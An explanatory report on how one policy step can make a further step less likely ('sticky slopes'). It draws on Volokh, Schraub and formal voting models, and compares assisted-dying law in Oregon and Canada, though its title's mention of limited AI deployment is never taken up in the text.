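# When a first policy step reduces the pressure for the next, and whether limited AI deployment does so

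## How one policy step can make the next less likely

People who make a slippery-slope argument oppose one measure, A, because they fear it will help bring about another, B, though they may have little against A itself. In American debates, A is often gun registration and B is gun confiscation. But A can also make B less likely than it would otherwise have been, by settling a dispute, satisfying some of the people who wanted more, or provoking opponents who had paid no attention before. Legal scholars have written a good deal about how A can lead to B, but rather little about how A can make B less likely. This second effect matters to anyone deciding whether to take a partial step, such as a gun law, a civil-rights statute or a narrow license for an AI system.

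### Volokh's definition, and an exception to it

In 2003 the American law professor Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, proposed a deliberately wide definition. A slippery slope exists whenever a person may well like A, but adopting A has the effect of "materially increasing the probability that others will bring about decision B", which the same person opposes. B need not be inevitable or follow logically from A. Legislators, voters and judges who do not share the objector's views will decide about B, so a sound distinction between A and B helps the objector only if they act on it. A minority of swing voters can be enough to bring about B. In a later article on same-sex marriage, Volokh (2005) called the slippery slope argument psychological rather than logical.

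Volokh used gun registration to show that one policy step can lead to a later one, here confiscation, by several separate paths. Registration might lead people to see gun ownership as a privilege granted by the state. It might seem too small a change to fight, and then add up with other small changes. It might give the gun-control movement momentum, or discourage people from buying guns and so shrink the bloc of voters who own them. The police would know which houses to search, which would make confiscation easier. And the register might provide the "probable cause" that American constitutional law requires for a search. Volokh found only the last two paths fairly plausible in this case.

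Volokh then briefly concedes that some mechanisms may work in the opposite direction. Gun registration might energize gun-rights groups and make them more effective at opposing broader controls. It might also prove useless or unduly intrusive, and lead some voters who had favored gun control to lose faith in it generally. The concession takes up about two sentences of an article more than a hundred pages long, because Volokh's subject was slippery slopes.

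The article also explains why A should have no effect on B in a very simple model of politics. Suppose that voters are fully rational, have unlimited time, and have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. A majority that rejects B today will then reject it tomorrow, whether or not A passes. The same reasoning rules out the reverse effect, in which a majority that wants B stops wanting it because it got A, though Volokh did not draw that conclusion. Both effects therefore depend on how real politics differs from the model. People have limited attention and rely on rules of thumb, and some have multi-peaked preferences, meaning they prefer both extremes to the middle.

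### Sticky slopes

David Schraub (2012) gave the reverse effect its name in *Sticky Slopes*, a working paper that the California Law Review published in 2013. The paper opens with two court rulings on same-sex marriage in which judges drew opposite lessons from the same kind of evidence.

Earlier legal gains for gay people helped the case for same-sex marriage in California. In May 2008 the state's Supreme Court struck down its ban on same-sex marriage in *In re Marriage Cases*, by four votes to three according to a summary from the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' association. The majority pointed to state laws against discrimination by sexual orientation in business, employment and housing, and to laws recognizing same-sex partners and parents. They held that these laws showed California had "repudiated past practices and policies" that denigrated gay people.

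Maryland's highest court had used similar laws in the opposite way the year before, in *Conaway v. Deane* (2007). Its reasoning depended on how strictly American judges examine a law that treats groups differently. Ordinarily they apply "rational basis" review, which upholds a law if it is rationally related to a legitimate purpose, and laws nearly always pass. If the law singles out a "suspect class", as laws that classify people by race do, the state must show a compelling interest, and courts usually strike the law down. In deciding whether a group is a suspect class, judges consider, among other things, whether it has so little political power that it needs special protection from majorities.

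The Maryland judges accepted that gay people had a history of unequal treatment. They then listed the state's protections in public accommodations, employment, housing and education, along with many regulations and court decisions, and found in such trends "an increasing political coming of age". They concluded that a group with that record was not powerless, so they applied ordinary review and upheld the marriage law. The majority added in a footnote that "the irony is not lost on us". The ACLU, a civil-liberties organization, reported that this vote was also four to three.

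The earlier gains may have mattered less to either result than the contrast suggests. The California majority denied that equal treatment depended on the statutes, which in its view merely recognized a capacity and a status that gay people already had. The Maryland majority had other grounds for its decision. Most courts had refused to treat gay people as a suspect class, and the judges were also unwilling to find, on the evidence available, that sexual orientation is immutable, which is another criterion for a suspect class. So the couples might well have lost even without any of Maryland's anti-discrimination laws.

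Schraub described the general idea as a sequence, O → A → B, where O is the status quo and A and B are two achievements that a social movement wants. A sticky slope exists when moving from O to A blocks or hinders the move to B. B may replace A, as marriage would replace civil unions, or exist alongside it, as a hate-crime statute exists alongside an employment law. Schraub wrote for movements that want both steps, whereas Volokh addressed people who could accept A but dread B. The process is the same for both audiences, and this report uses a neutral term, "stabilizing mechanism", for any process by which adopting A makes B less likely than if A were not adopted.

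Schraub sorted sticky slopes, in which one policy step (A) makes the next (B) less likely, by their cause. In the simple type, opponents of A reuse their arguments to fight B and rally support by recalling their defeat. In the doctrinal type, a legal rule makes A a reason against B. In the "wrong argument" type, the reasoning that won A hinders B. In the exhaustion type, people lose the political will to do more after A. In the "aversive" type, which draws on psychological research about people who hold prejudices they disapprove of, people treat their past support for A as proof that their opposition to B has nothing to do with bigotry.

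*Conaway* is the model of the doctrinal type. Schraub observed that groups with an established level of judicial protection generally keep it when their circumstances change, so the difficulty falls on groups whose campaigns became politically viable more recently. *Sticky Slopes* (2008), the blog post in which Schraub first set out the idea, described a narrow band of influence within which a minority can hope for help from judges. A group with too little influence cannot get judges' attention, and if it has too much, they say it does not need them. Church-state law has a related rule that directs judges to be suspicious when certain groups gain too much public power. The doctrinal type binds only judges who are choosing a standard of review. A legislature can still enact B by statute, and the influence that hurt the Maryland couples in court could have helped them with legislators.

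In the "wrong argument" type, advocates facing skeptical judges sensibly present their claim in its smallest and least offensive form, and they win. Judges then assess later, larger claims using the reasoning behind that victory. Schraub's example is the early civil-rights movement, which won cases by arguing that the law should be colorblind. In Schraub's account, that success later held back further reform, because opponents could use the same principle against measures that take race into account to reduce inequality. Schraub conceded that some people would call those later outcomes civil-rights victories. On that view, the case is not a sticky slope, because the movement's goal was never the further reform Schraub has in mind.

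Schraub distinguished causal sticky slopes, in which A makes B harder to get, from pretextual ones, in which someone who would have opposed B anyway cites A as a respectable reason. The clearest causal case is a movement with enough political capital for only one of two goals. The pretextual kind goes back to the 2008 post, which raised the suspicion that judges interpret a minority's power to suit their policy preferences. Judges who favor reform would treat that power as evidence that discrimination is out of date, while those who oppose reform would treat it as evidence that the group can look after itself. If the suspicion is right, a judge citing A as a reason against B is poor evidence that A made B less likely. The same caution applies when a judge cites A in favor of B.

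### Comparing adoption with refusal

A claim that A stabilized matters is a claim about two possible futures. One has to compare the chance of B if A is adopted with the chance of B if A is refused. In symbols, A stabilizes when

P(B | A adopted) < P(B | A refused),

and it starts a slippery slope when the inequality is materially reversed.

Suppose that B follows within ten years in 30% of the places that adopt A, and in 40% of otherwise similar places that refuse it. Of a hundred places that adopt A, thirty go on to adopt B, and an opponent of A could cite them as evidence that A leads to B. But if the same hundred had refused A, about forty would have adopted B, so A lowered the chance of B by ten percentage points, or a quarter. Conversely, if B follows in 10% of the places that adopt A but in only 2% of those that refuse it, A makes B more likely, even though most places that adopt A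 don't go on to B.

Comparing the chance of B before and after A gives wrong answers for a similar reason. Suppose the chance was 15% in the decade before A and rose to 30% afterwards. If growing demand for B would have raised it to 40% had A been refused, then A made B less likely, even though the increase looks like a slippery slope.

Volokh's 2003 article ends with two newspaper cuttings about smoking rules in Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993 the vice chairwoman of the town's health commission denied that there was any "slippery slope" toward a total ban on smoking in public places; the commission's concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. In 1999 Princeton would still have looked like a place where the limits had held, so a claim of stability should state the period it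 covers. We also cannot tell from the sequence alone whether the first measure helped to produce the ban or whether attitudes to smoking would have produced it anyway.

The fact that one policy came before another doesn't show that it led to the other, though campaigners often argue as if it did. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *ENDA and the Path to Same-Sex Marriage*, which opposed a federal employment non-discrimination bill, noted that no state had redefined marriage by legislation without first banning discrimination by sexual orientation. We would expect this pattern if non-discrimination laws led to same-sex marriage, but also if growing acceptance of gay people produced both, with the less controversial law coming first. The paper also gave some better evidence, which is that several state courts had cited such laws in rulings for same-sex couples, though the courts may have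 used the laws as a pretext.

The places that adopt A also differ from those that refuse it. A strong movement will tend to win both A and B, which makes A seem more likely to lead to B than it is. A can also seem to prevent B when legislators grant it as a token in places where B was never within reach. Refusing A can affect B too. Volokh noted that blocking A can make B more likely if voters who think something must be done are offended by the obstinacy of those who blocked it. Volokh had wanted to include case studies of real slippery slopes but gave up because it is generally very hard to tell whether A caused B or B would have come anyway. Volokh therefore argued from hypothetical cases and called for studies of slopes on which no slippage occurred, a call that applies directly to mechanisms by which A makes B less likely.

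### Four routes to a lower chance of B

Adopting A can reduce the chance of B by four main routes.

- **Settlement:** the two sides reach terms that each prefers to further fighting, as in a coupled deal, where each wins one change and concedes another.
- **Lower demand:** A gives some supporters enough of what they wanted that they stop pressing for B, or uses up the political will for it.
- **A barred option:** A comes with a rule, a legal doctrine or a hard-to-change limit that stands in the way of B.
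- **Stronger opposition:** the adoption of A provokes resistance that would not otherwise have arisen and that carries over to the fight about B.

Schraub's types fall mostly under three of these. Exhaustion is a form of lower demand, and the aversive type roughly is too. Doctrinal and "wrong argument" slopes bar an option, and the simple type works through opposition. Settlement is largely missing from the scheme, perhaps because a movement that has settled is no longer seeking a B.

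These routes can operate alongside the slippery mechanisms, and a single measure may set off several at once. Gun registration could make confiscation easier and also strengthen gun-rights groups, and only the net effect matters for the test. A movement's own supporters can also react to a victory in different ways. Schraub drew on work by the political scientist Devashree Gupta, who distinguished "bandwagoning", in which success attracts support, from "satiety", in which moderate members feel satisfied and drift away. In data on the American movement against the death penalty, Gupta found a curved relationship between political success and the flow of resources into and out of its organizations. If that pattern is general, knowing that a movement won something is not enough to tell whether the win will strengthen or weaken it.

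### Refusing a good measure for fear of the next

Volokh described a "slippery slope inefficiency," in which policy A fails, even though it would be good for society and many people agree that it would, because some swing voters worry that it will lead to policy B. Gun owners, for example, may not support a modest control that they would accept if they were sure it was the last. This worry can be reasonable. Voters know little about how a fight over A will change the strength of the lobbies, but they can see that people who want B support A. Volokh defended a rule of thumb of opposing even modest proposals from such people.

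The marriage rulings are a real example. *California Supreme Court Holds That California Must Recognize Same-Sex Marriage*, a 2008 post on Volokh's blog, recalled that supporters of earlier gay-rights measures had denied that those measures led toward same-sex marriage. One backer of a local registry for domestic partners had said the proposal "really does very little". The California judges then cited laws of this sort in requiring the state to recognize same-sex marriage. *The (limited?) potential of the California marriage decision*, a post by another contributor to the blog, pointed out that opponents in other states could now warn legislators against any recognition of gay couples, because judges might later require the state to allow same-sex marriage. If some legislators heeded the warning, couples in those states lost a limited measure that might otherwise have passed.

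Volokh listed three ways to reduce the inefficiency, all of which work by making B less likely once A is in place:

- **Strong constitutional protection for substantive rights.** If a constitution protects gun ownership or abortion, even with exceptions, people can vote for a small burden on the right with less fear that a large one will follow.
- **Weak "rational basis" review under equality rules.** An equality rule can turn A into B by itself, because judges may hold that a state which grants A cannot fairly withhold B. Deferential review leaves the legislature's line where the legislature drew it.
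- **Proposals in which both sides win something and lose something.** A bill might pair a new gun control with the relaxation of an existing one, so that neither side comes out looking stronger. An ordinary halfway compromise lacks this property, since it still moves policy in one direction.

Volokh offered these as hypotheses and did not test them, but the marriage cases illustrate the point about judicial review. After *Conaway*, a Maryland legislator who favored anti-discrimination laws but opposed same-sex marriage had less reason to fear that the state's judges would use those laws as a basis for requiring same-sex marriage, whereas in California that fear would have been justified.

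Whether that security was good depends on one's view of B. For the couples who lost in Maryland, it meant that their earlier successes had helped to justify denying them marriage. Someone who favors gun registration but dreads confiscation can accept registration only if policy firmly stops there. A stabilizing mechanism can protect a sound limit or block a needed reform, and it works the same way in both cases. Schraub made the same point about slippery slopes, which please people who want B as much as they alarm people who do not.

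The same inefficiency can arise when supporters of B reject A because they expect policy to stop there. Schraub cited some environmental groups' opposition to the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009, which would have created a cap-and-trade system for greenhouse gases in the United States. One coalition asked how anyone would mobilize the public for the necessary later steps once officials and the media had called the bill a landmark. A modest measure can thus lose votes from opponents of B who think it will bring B closer and from supporters of B who think it will put B out of reach. The two groups cannot both be right about the measure's net effect, but each has a reason to vote against it given its own forecast.

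## Compromises and the conditions under which they last

A compromise can end a dispute even if hardly anyone thinks it right in principle. Volokh imagined voters deciding whether to put police cameras on street corners. Thirty percent want no cameras (0, the status quo), 40% want cameras without face recognition or stored recordings (A), and 30% want cameras with both (B). Their preferences are single-peaked, so voters at each extreme prefer A to the opposite extreme. The moderates can vote with those who want B to move from 0 to A, and then with those who want 0 to block B, so no majority wants to leave A once it is in place.

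The same reasoning works for any number of options on a line. When voters are arranged in order of their favorites, the median voter is the one in the middle. The median voter opposes any move away from their favorite, as does everyone whose favorite lies in the opposite direction, so the median voter's favorite beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote. Adopting it settles the matter until enough people change their preferences. Besides single-peaked preferences, this result needs an open agenda, meaning that anyone can propose an alternative. Otherwise the median voter's favorite might never come to a vote.

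### When some voters like the middle option least

Suppose that three blocs of equal size rank the options like this:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates | A | 0 | B |
| Expansionists | B | A | 0 |
| All-or-nothing voters | 0 | B | A |

A beats 0 with the votes of the moderates and the expansionists. B then beats A with the votes of the expansionists and the all-or-nothing voters. If someone had proposed B at the start, it would have lost to 0, because the moderates and the all-or-nothing voters both prefer 0. The moderates voted for their favorite and ended up with the option they like least. This is possible because the all-or-nothing voters have multi-peaked preferences, with A in last place.

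Volokh suggested several reasons why people might oppose B at the start but support it once A is in place. Some would rather not pay for cameras, but want full surveillance if the money is going to be spent anyway. Others would leave marijuana legal, but think a ban the police barely enforce teaches contempt for the law. And some oppose school vouchers, but think vouchers for secular schools alone discriminate against religious families.

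With the rankings in the table, policy need not stop at B. No change beats B by two blocs to one, so policy could cycle from 0 to A to B and back to 0. It stays at B only if something deters or prevents reversal. Money already spent can deter it, since people who objected to the price of the cameras gain little by removing them after the purchase. A rule requiring more than a bare majority can also stop the cycle, but a threshold below two-thirds would not do so here, because each winning side has two-thirds of the vote.

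Volokh's marijuana example shows how such a rule can work. Any change in the law needs 55% of the vote. A strictly enforced ban (B) gets only 50% against legal marijuana, so it can't pass directly. But a lightly enforced ban (A) passes with 60%, and the strict ban then replaces it, also with 60%. A proposal to make marijuana legal again gets only 50%, so the strict ban stays. Only 30% of the voters have multi-peaked preferences.

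The example also contains the opposite effect, which Volokh mentioned in a footnote. Ten percent of the voters rank the light ban first, the strict ban second and legal marijuana last. They would vote for a strict ban over no ban, but against it once they have a light one. The 20% who rank the light ban last, and legal marijuana first, outweigh them. More generally, if people's rankings stay fixed, adopting A changes the share of the vote for B by

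(share of voters who rank 0 > B > A) − (share who rank A > B > 0),

because everyone else votes the same way on B whether the alternative is 0 or A. If those two groups in the marijuana example swapped sizes, the strict ban would have 60% support before the light ban and 50% after it. The light ban would then keep the strict one out.

If everyone has single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks A last, so having A in place can only reduce the vote for B. This doesn't change the final outcome when the agenda is open, because the median voter's favorite wins anyway, but it matters a good deal when someone controls which options voters can choose between.

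### When one side controls the agenda

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal studied votes of this kind. A school board or similar body proposes a budget, and residents vote on it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback fixed by law, such as last year's budget or nothing at all. Only the body that drafts the budget, which they called the agenda setter, can make proposals, so the median voter cannot simply hold out for a better offer.

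Suppose that the deciding voter's ideal policy is 4, the proposer wants 10, and the status quo is 0. The voter dislikes a shortfall and an excess equally, so 8 is exactly as bad as 0. The voter will accept anything up to 8, and the proposer asks for 8. Now suppose that opponents of large change concede 3 before the proposer acts. The status quo is then only 1 short of the voter's ideal, and the voter will accept nothing above 5. In general, if the voter's ideal is r and the status quo s is below it, the most that the voter will accept is

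2r − s.

Each unit that opponents concede lowers the most the proposer can get by one unit. If they concede the full 4, the proposer can get nothing more.

The concession of 3 rules out an outcome of 8, so it is stabilizing in the sense used in this report. But policy does not stay at 3, because the proposer can still move it to 5. Someone who had opposed any change would see two steps in the same direction and could easily call it a slippery slope, even though policy would have gone to 8 without the concession. Only a compromise at the deciding voter's ideal leaves no room for another step.

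Romer and Rosenthal proved a more general version for a setter who wants the largest possible budget. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, raising it can lower the budget the setter can pass, and never increases it. A large majority of voters may therefore be better off if officials can impose some tax without asking them, because the threat of having no services then disappears. Romer and Rosenthal pointed to Oregon's school districts as a possible test. Each district's fallback grew by 6% a year from a base tied to its spending in 1916, so fallbacks varied widely for reasons that current officials did not control. If the model is right, districts with lower fallbacks should pass larger budgets than other districts whose voters want similar schools, as long as the fallbacks are below what the median voter wants.

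In the model, opponents of a large change have a reason to offer a small one, and its advocates have a reason to refuse. A movement that wants 10 may do better to leave policy at 0 and ask for 8 later than to accept 3 now and later get 5. The environmental groups that opposed the Waxman-Markey climate bill reasoned in roughly this way. Refusing is risky, because the movement gets nothing while it waits and gains only if it can later put its own proposal to a deciding voter who is still unhappy with the status quo. A concession also reduces what the movement can get later only if it is large enough relative to what the deciding voter wants. If that voter's ideal is 7, the voter will accept up to 14 from a status quo of 0 and up to 11 from a status quo of 3, so the movement gets 10 either way.

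### When power may change hands

Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote, with no uncertainty about who would propose or decide. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, extended the analysis to two rounds with an election in between. Whatever passes in the first round becomes the status quo in the second. The election may replace the proposer, or the "veto player" whose consent the proposer needs, or both. A proposer who cares only about the first round moves policy as far as the veto player will allow. One who also cares about the second round may hold back, for two reasons.

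The first reason is the hope of a better opportunity. On the scale above, suppose the next deciding voter will have an ideal of 5 rather than 4. A reformer who keeps control of the agenda can then get 10 if policy is still at 0, but if the reformer has already taken 8, the new voter will refuse to go further. The second reason is fear of losing power. Suppose instead that the next deciding voter's ideal is 2 and the next proposer wants to undo the reform. If policy is at 8, that voter would accept anything down to −4, well below the starting point, but if policy is at 3, the voter would accept nothing below 1. A large early win can thus leave the deciding voter dissatisfied enough to accept a large reversal.

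If the next proposer and the next veto player are likely to want opposite things, both reasons disappear. Neither can change the policy without the other, so the first-round policy stays in place, and a reformer should take as much as possible now. A policy's durability depends on whether the likely proposer and the likely veto player can agree on a replacement. Buisseret and Bernhardt stressed that moderation does not by itself make a policy more durable. A compromise that would survive divided government may be replaced quickly when one party controls both positions.

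In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, an opponent of reform may even propose more of it than a reformer would. This happens if reformers are likely to hold both positions after the election and politicians care enough about the future. The opponent concedes some reform to prevent a larger one, while the reformer waits for the larger one. They illustrated this with British governments' attempts to reform the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber. In 1958, a Conservative government let people without inherited titles join the chamber, over Labour's objections. In 1969, left-wing Labour members who wanted to abolish the chamber helped to defeat their own government's reform. These episodes show that politicians do reason this way, but not that the chamber would have been abolished without the 1958 act.

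For most advocates, though, the case for waiting is weaker than the slogan "all or nothing" implies. Buisseret and Bernhardt considered what happens when the next veto player becomes more likely to be a progressive and less likely to be a conservative. A reformer responds by asking for less now only if the chance of still controlling the agenda exceeds

1/2 + m/(2e),

where m and e measure how far the ideals of these veto players and of the proposers are from the center. If the veto players are a quarter as extreme as the proposers, the chance has to exceed 62.5%. The threshold is above one half because proposers in the model are averse to risk, and fear a hostile majority more than they value a friendly one. Good news about the next legislature is therefore a reason to wait only for reformers who are fairly confident of staying in charge.

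Most of this analysis assumes that the veto player judges each proposal only by its immediate effect. Buisseret and Bernhardt also considered a veto player who looks ahead. A centrist may then accept a policy worse than the status quo to prevent something more extreme later, or reject an attractive policy because of where it would lead. In the simple example above, looking ahead makes the deciding voter more willing to accept the concession. Accepting 3 now leads to 5, which is 1 away from the voter's ideal, while refusing it leads to 8, which is 4 away. These results come from a mathematical model, and real politicians rarely know one another's ideal policies so exactly.

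### Deals in which both sides win

Legislators judge how strong a lobby is partly by guessing from its recent wins and losses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Momentum Slippery Slopes*, an online version of part of Volokh's article, described how one victory might therefore lead to another. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Charles Schumer, then a congressman, declared that "the stranglehold of the NRA on Congress is now broken". Legislators who had feared the National Rifle Association might conclude that opposing it was safer than they had thought. Activists and donors might also become more willing to work for further controls, because people prefer to spend time and money on fights they might win. Volokh acknowledged that, in hindsight, momentum did not seem to have had this effect in the Brady case.

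If gun-control groups ask for a strict law and get a mild one, legislators may still lower their estimate of the gun lobby's power. Volokh expected no predictable effect on these estimates from a deal that gives each side a gain, such as a new gun control paired with the relaxation of an old one.

That expectation seems reasonable, but it depends on people seeing the two halves as roughly equal. If one half is trivial, reporters and lobbyists will soon name a winner. A coupled deal also addresses only slippery slopes that depend on political momentum. If a legislature trades a gun register for looser rules on carrying guns, perhaps neither side gains momentum, but the register still makes confiscation easier. The all-or-nothing voters in the earlier example would still prefer B to A, whatever the other side received in exchange.

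A legislature also cannot bind later ones. A small example arose after Volokh wrote a newspaper article supporting red-light cameras. Readers pointed out that drivers could avoid tickets by wearing floppy hats and large sunglasses, and that the public might then demand a law making the car's owner liable no matter who was driving. People who wanted the cameras but opposed owner liability could ask legislators to prohibit it in the same law. Volokh thought such a clause might have some moral or political influence on later legislatures, though it would not bind them.

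Volokh left open whether unentrenched deals can be reliable more generally. Interest groups have a permanent presence and deal repeatedly with the same opponents and legislators, so they may be able to make bargains that unorganized voters could not. A group that breaks one bargain will find the next harder to get. A coupled deal also gives each side something that the other can try to take back. If gun-control groups later push for a stricter law, gun-rights groups can reopen the part of the bargain that favored gun control.

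This threat works only while both sides remain strong enough to carry it out and both halves of the deal can be reversed. A side that traded a continuing restriction for a single payment has already spent the payment, and its opponents have little to lose by asking for more. An election that destroys one side's influence has a similar effect. The groups' leaders may want to honor the bargain, but a new majority that took no part in it may see no reason to. Putting the limit in a constitution would reduce this risk but would make mistakes harder to correct.

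Advocacy groups also seldom disband after a victory. They have paid staff who want to keep working, as well as volunteers, donors and media contacts, and Volokh thought they would probably back a new proposal. A compromise is therefore unlikely to last if it depends on one side disbanding. But the groups that lost also remain, and they have strong reason to watch for violations. Volokh credited organizations such as the ACLU with helping to keep sensible regulations from turning into broader prohibitions. A group that survives may still be weaker than before. Volokh quoted a journalist who reported that the NRA's membership fell after its preferred candidates did well in the 1994 election, partly because it had raised its dues and partly because members no longer felt threatened.

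Victory can change who leads a movement as well as how strong it is. Volokh noted that winning may strengthen the leaders whose strategy succeeded, while losing may discredit the current leaders and bring in more radical or more moderate ones. The leaders who negotiated a coupled deal will be in a good position to defend it if members see it as a success, but if members see it as a surrender, the next leaders may have won their posts by promising to undo it.

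### Lines that someone can defend later

Whether a limit lasts depends on arguments as well as votes and lobbying, because judges, officials and legislators often have to give reasons for their decisions. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), Rizzo and Whitman described slippery slopes as slopes of arguments, in which accepting one argument makes people more likely to accept another. On this view, a limit is safer if people can explain why it falls where it does, and the explanation has to convince the original negotiators' successors too.

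Rizzo and Whitman gave the example of a rule that the state may execute murderers with an IQ of at least 71, but not those with a lower one. The rule is clear and easy to apply, and it stops officials from shifting the limit case by case. But people can still argue for changing the rule itself. Someone can ask why a person with an IQ of 70 should be treated differently from a person with an IQ of 71, and if 70 becomes the new limit, the same question arises about 69. The rule's defenders may become less willing to defend it because they know that the exact number is arbitrary.

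They contrasted this with a rule that permits abortion only until the fetus has a functioning cerebral cortex, the part of the brain responsible for many of the capacities that people associate with being a person. Although fetal development is gradual, this line rests on a theory about what matters morally, so people who accept the theory have a reason to keep the line where it is. The rule gives no such reason to those who think human life deserves full protection from conception, so it would not settle the dispute with them. Rizzo and Whitman did not think any such rule was infallible protection against slippery slopes.

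Compromises are especially prone to slippage because the people who make them usually hold different theories. Rizzo and Whitman argued that slippage is more likely when decision makers disagree about theory, since more theories provide more ways to justify an extension. It is also more likely when the accepted theory is vague, when the facts needed to apply it are hard to obtain, or when the broader tradition of thought places few limits on new theories. Legislators sometimes increase the risk by writing vague laws to avoid deciding a contested question. People who understand a word such as "coercion" differently can all vote for a law that uses it, but judges later have to decide what the word covers, and may stretch it a little further in each case.

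A coupled deal can have the same weakness. Trading an unrelated concession for A may win enough votes, but it gives a later judge no reason to treat A differently from B. The voucher example shows that a poorly justified line can also change how people vote. If vouchers for secular schools alone look like unfair discrimination, some people who opposed all vouchers will come to support vouchers for religious schools too. If there were a good reason for the distinction, fewer voters would regard the compromise as the worst of the three options.

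Principle probably matters less for decisions that nobody has to justify in detail. A town can spend $4 million a year on its parks for decades without a principled reason for choosing that figure over $5 million, as long as the median voter likes the amount. Courts and regulators have a harder task because they must explain why one case falls inside a limit and a similar case falls outside it.

Together, these arguments suggest that a compromise is more likely to last under the following conditions:

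- **The deciding voter is close to satisfied.** Little discontent then remains for either side to use in pushing policy further or reversing it.
- **Few people like it least.** In particular, the people who would switch from opposing B to supporting it once A is in place are fewer than those who would switch the other way.
- **Likely future majorities cannot agree on a replacement.** One election is not enough to give the same side control of both the agenda and the deciding vote.
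- **Neither side looks like the winner.** Both have gained something of comparable value.
- **Both sides can punish a breach.** They remain organized, and each still has something that the other wants to keep.
- **Someone can defend the line.** People who did not negotiate the compromise can give a reason for stopping there that others will accept.

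## Limited reforms that held and limited reforms that were extended

Most of these conditions come from models and invented examples. Volokh wanted real cases in which slippage seemed plausible but did not occur. Such cases are most informative when compared with similar reforms that were later extended, and assisted dying allows the closest comparison.

### Assisted dying in Oregon

Oregon's voters approved the Death with Dignity Act in 1994. It took effect in October 1997, and the next month voters refused to repeal it. The act lets doctors prescribe a lethal drug to an adult who can make medical decisions and has an illness that will lead to death within six months. Patients must take the drug themselves. Critics feared that the next step (B) would be assisted death for people who are not dying. Oregon has not taken that step in 29 years. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with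 Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) still lists the six-month prognosis as a requirement, and a 2019 bill to remove it failed.

Legislators have loosened the act in other ways. Since 2020, patients with fewer than 15 days to live have been exempt from the usual waiting periods, and 30% of those who received prescriptions in 2025 had this exemption. In 2023 the legislature dropped the rule that patients must live in Oregon, after the state settled a lawsuit over it. That change extended eligibility to nonresidents but not to more medical conditions. Only 37 of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025 lived outside Oregon.

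Practice has also changed without changes to the text. Cancer accounted for 71% of deaths under the act up to 2023 and 61% in 2025. Over the same periods, the median length of the patient-physician relationship fell from nine weeks to four, and the share of patients referred for psychiatric evaluation fell from 2.7% to 0.5%. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether doctors became less careful about approvals or whether more patients came to them late in an illness.

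The Oregon Health Authority counted 400 deaths under the act in 2025, about 1.0% of all deaths in the state, compared with 421 in 2024. This apparent fall may well disappear when the 2025 count is updated, because the 2024 count was only 376 when the agency first reported it in *Aid-in-dying deaths drop while prescriptions increase, OHA report shows* (2025).

### Canada's wider law

Canada's Parliament legalized medical assistance in dying (MAID) in 2016 for adults with a "grievous and irremediable" condition whose natural death was "reasonably foreseeable". The law required no specific prognosis, and it allowed a doctor or nurse practitioner to administer the drug. The Department of Justice Canada described the result as an end-of-life regime. But the same law required the government to start independent reviews of whether to extend MAID to mature minors, people making requests in advance,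 and people whose only medical condition was a mental illness.

Canada's requirement that a person's death be reasonably foreseeable to qualify for medical assistance in dying (MAID) lasted less than five years. In 2019 a Quebec judge ruled in *Truchon v. Canada* for two plaintiffs with severe disabilities who were not near death. The federal government chose not to appeal, and in March 2021 Parliament extended MAID to people whose death was not reasonably foreseeable.

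Canada has so far not extended assisted dying to people whose only condition is a mental illness. The government's 2021 bill excluded them, but the Senate added a clause ending the exclusion after 18 months, which the House of Commons lengthened to two years, according to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-62*. Parliament has since postponed the expiry twice, first to March 2024 and then to March 2027. A new bill would keep the exclusion in place by removing its expiry date, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026). The same bill would allow advance requests, in which people who expect to lose the capacity to consent, for example because of Alzheimer's disease, set out when they would want an assisted death. Advance requests would be allowed only in provinces that pass their own legislation for them, according to Aiello's *Liberals table bill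 restricting access to MAID for mental illness* (2026).

The bill resembles a coupled deal, since opponents of expansion win on mental illness and supporters win on advance requests. The government also benefits from an unusual fallback, because the exclusion expires on March 17, 2027 if the bill fails. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a proposer gets more when the deciding voter dislikes the fallback, and the government can similarly attach advance requests to a measure that many members want urgently. Conservatives asked the government to split the bill. Morrison (2026), in *Liberals limit debate on assisted dying bill as Conservatives call for changes*, reported that Justice Minister Sean Fraser answered calls for longer debate by pointing to the deadline, which concerned an issue with "a greater consensus".

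MPs sent the bill to committee on November 17, 2026, by 225 votes to 89. According to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026), nearly 40 Conservatives voted for it, and a Liberal who had chaired a committee on assisted dying agreed that the two subjects deserved separate votes. In early December the bill was still before Parliament. In a press conference notice, *Bill C-41, “Medical Assistance in Dying Safeguards Act”* (2026), the Euthanasia Prevention Coalition acknowledged that the bill would block MAID for mental illness alone, but objected to advance requests.

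Even if the bill passes, the exclusion may not be secure. Moodie, Wallin and Wells, three senators on the committee that had recommended it, called the committee's process flawed in a *Dissenting Report* (2026) and asked the government to refer the question to the Supreme Court. Advance requests would also not become available everywhere. *Bill C-41 and Advance Requests for MAiD* (MAiD in Canada, Magennis and Carlson, 2026), an advocacy newsletter, listed Quebec as already allowing them, Alberta and Saskatchewan as refusing, and several other provinces as undecided.

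### Growth in use and growth in eligibility

Canada had 16,499 assisted deaths in 2024, about 5% of all deaths, according to official data reported by Ritchie (2025). A total like this can rise because more eligible people use the law (growth in use) or because the law covers more people (growth in eligibility). People often cite such totals as evidence of a slippery slope, although the original slippery slope argument was usually about eligibility.

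The official figures separate the two fairly well. Only 4.4% of people who had an assisted death in 2024 belonged to the group that Parliament added in 2021, those whose death was not reasonably foreseeable. That is a little over 700 people, or about 0.2% of all deaths in Canada, so leaving them out barely changes the share of deaths that were assisted. The fastest growth reported in *More than 16,000 Canadians died by MAID in 2024* (Kirkey, 2025) also came before the extension. Assisted deaths rose by 36.8% between 2019 and 2020 but by only 6.9% between 2023 and 2024.

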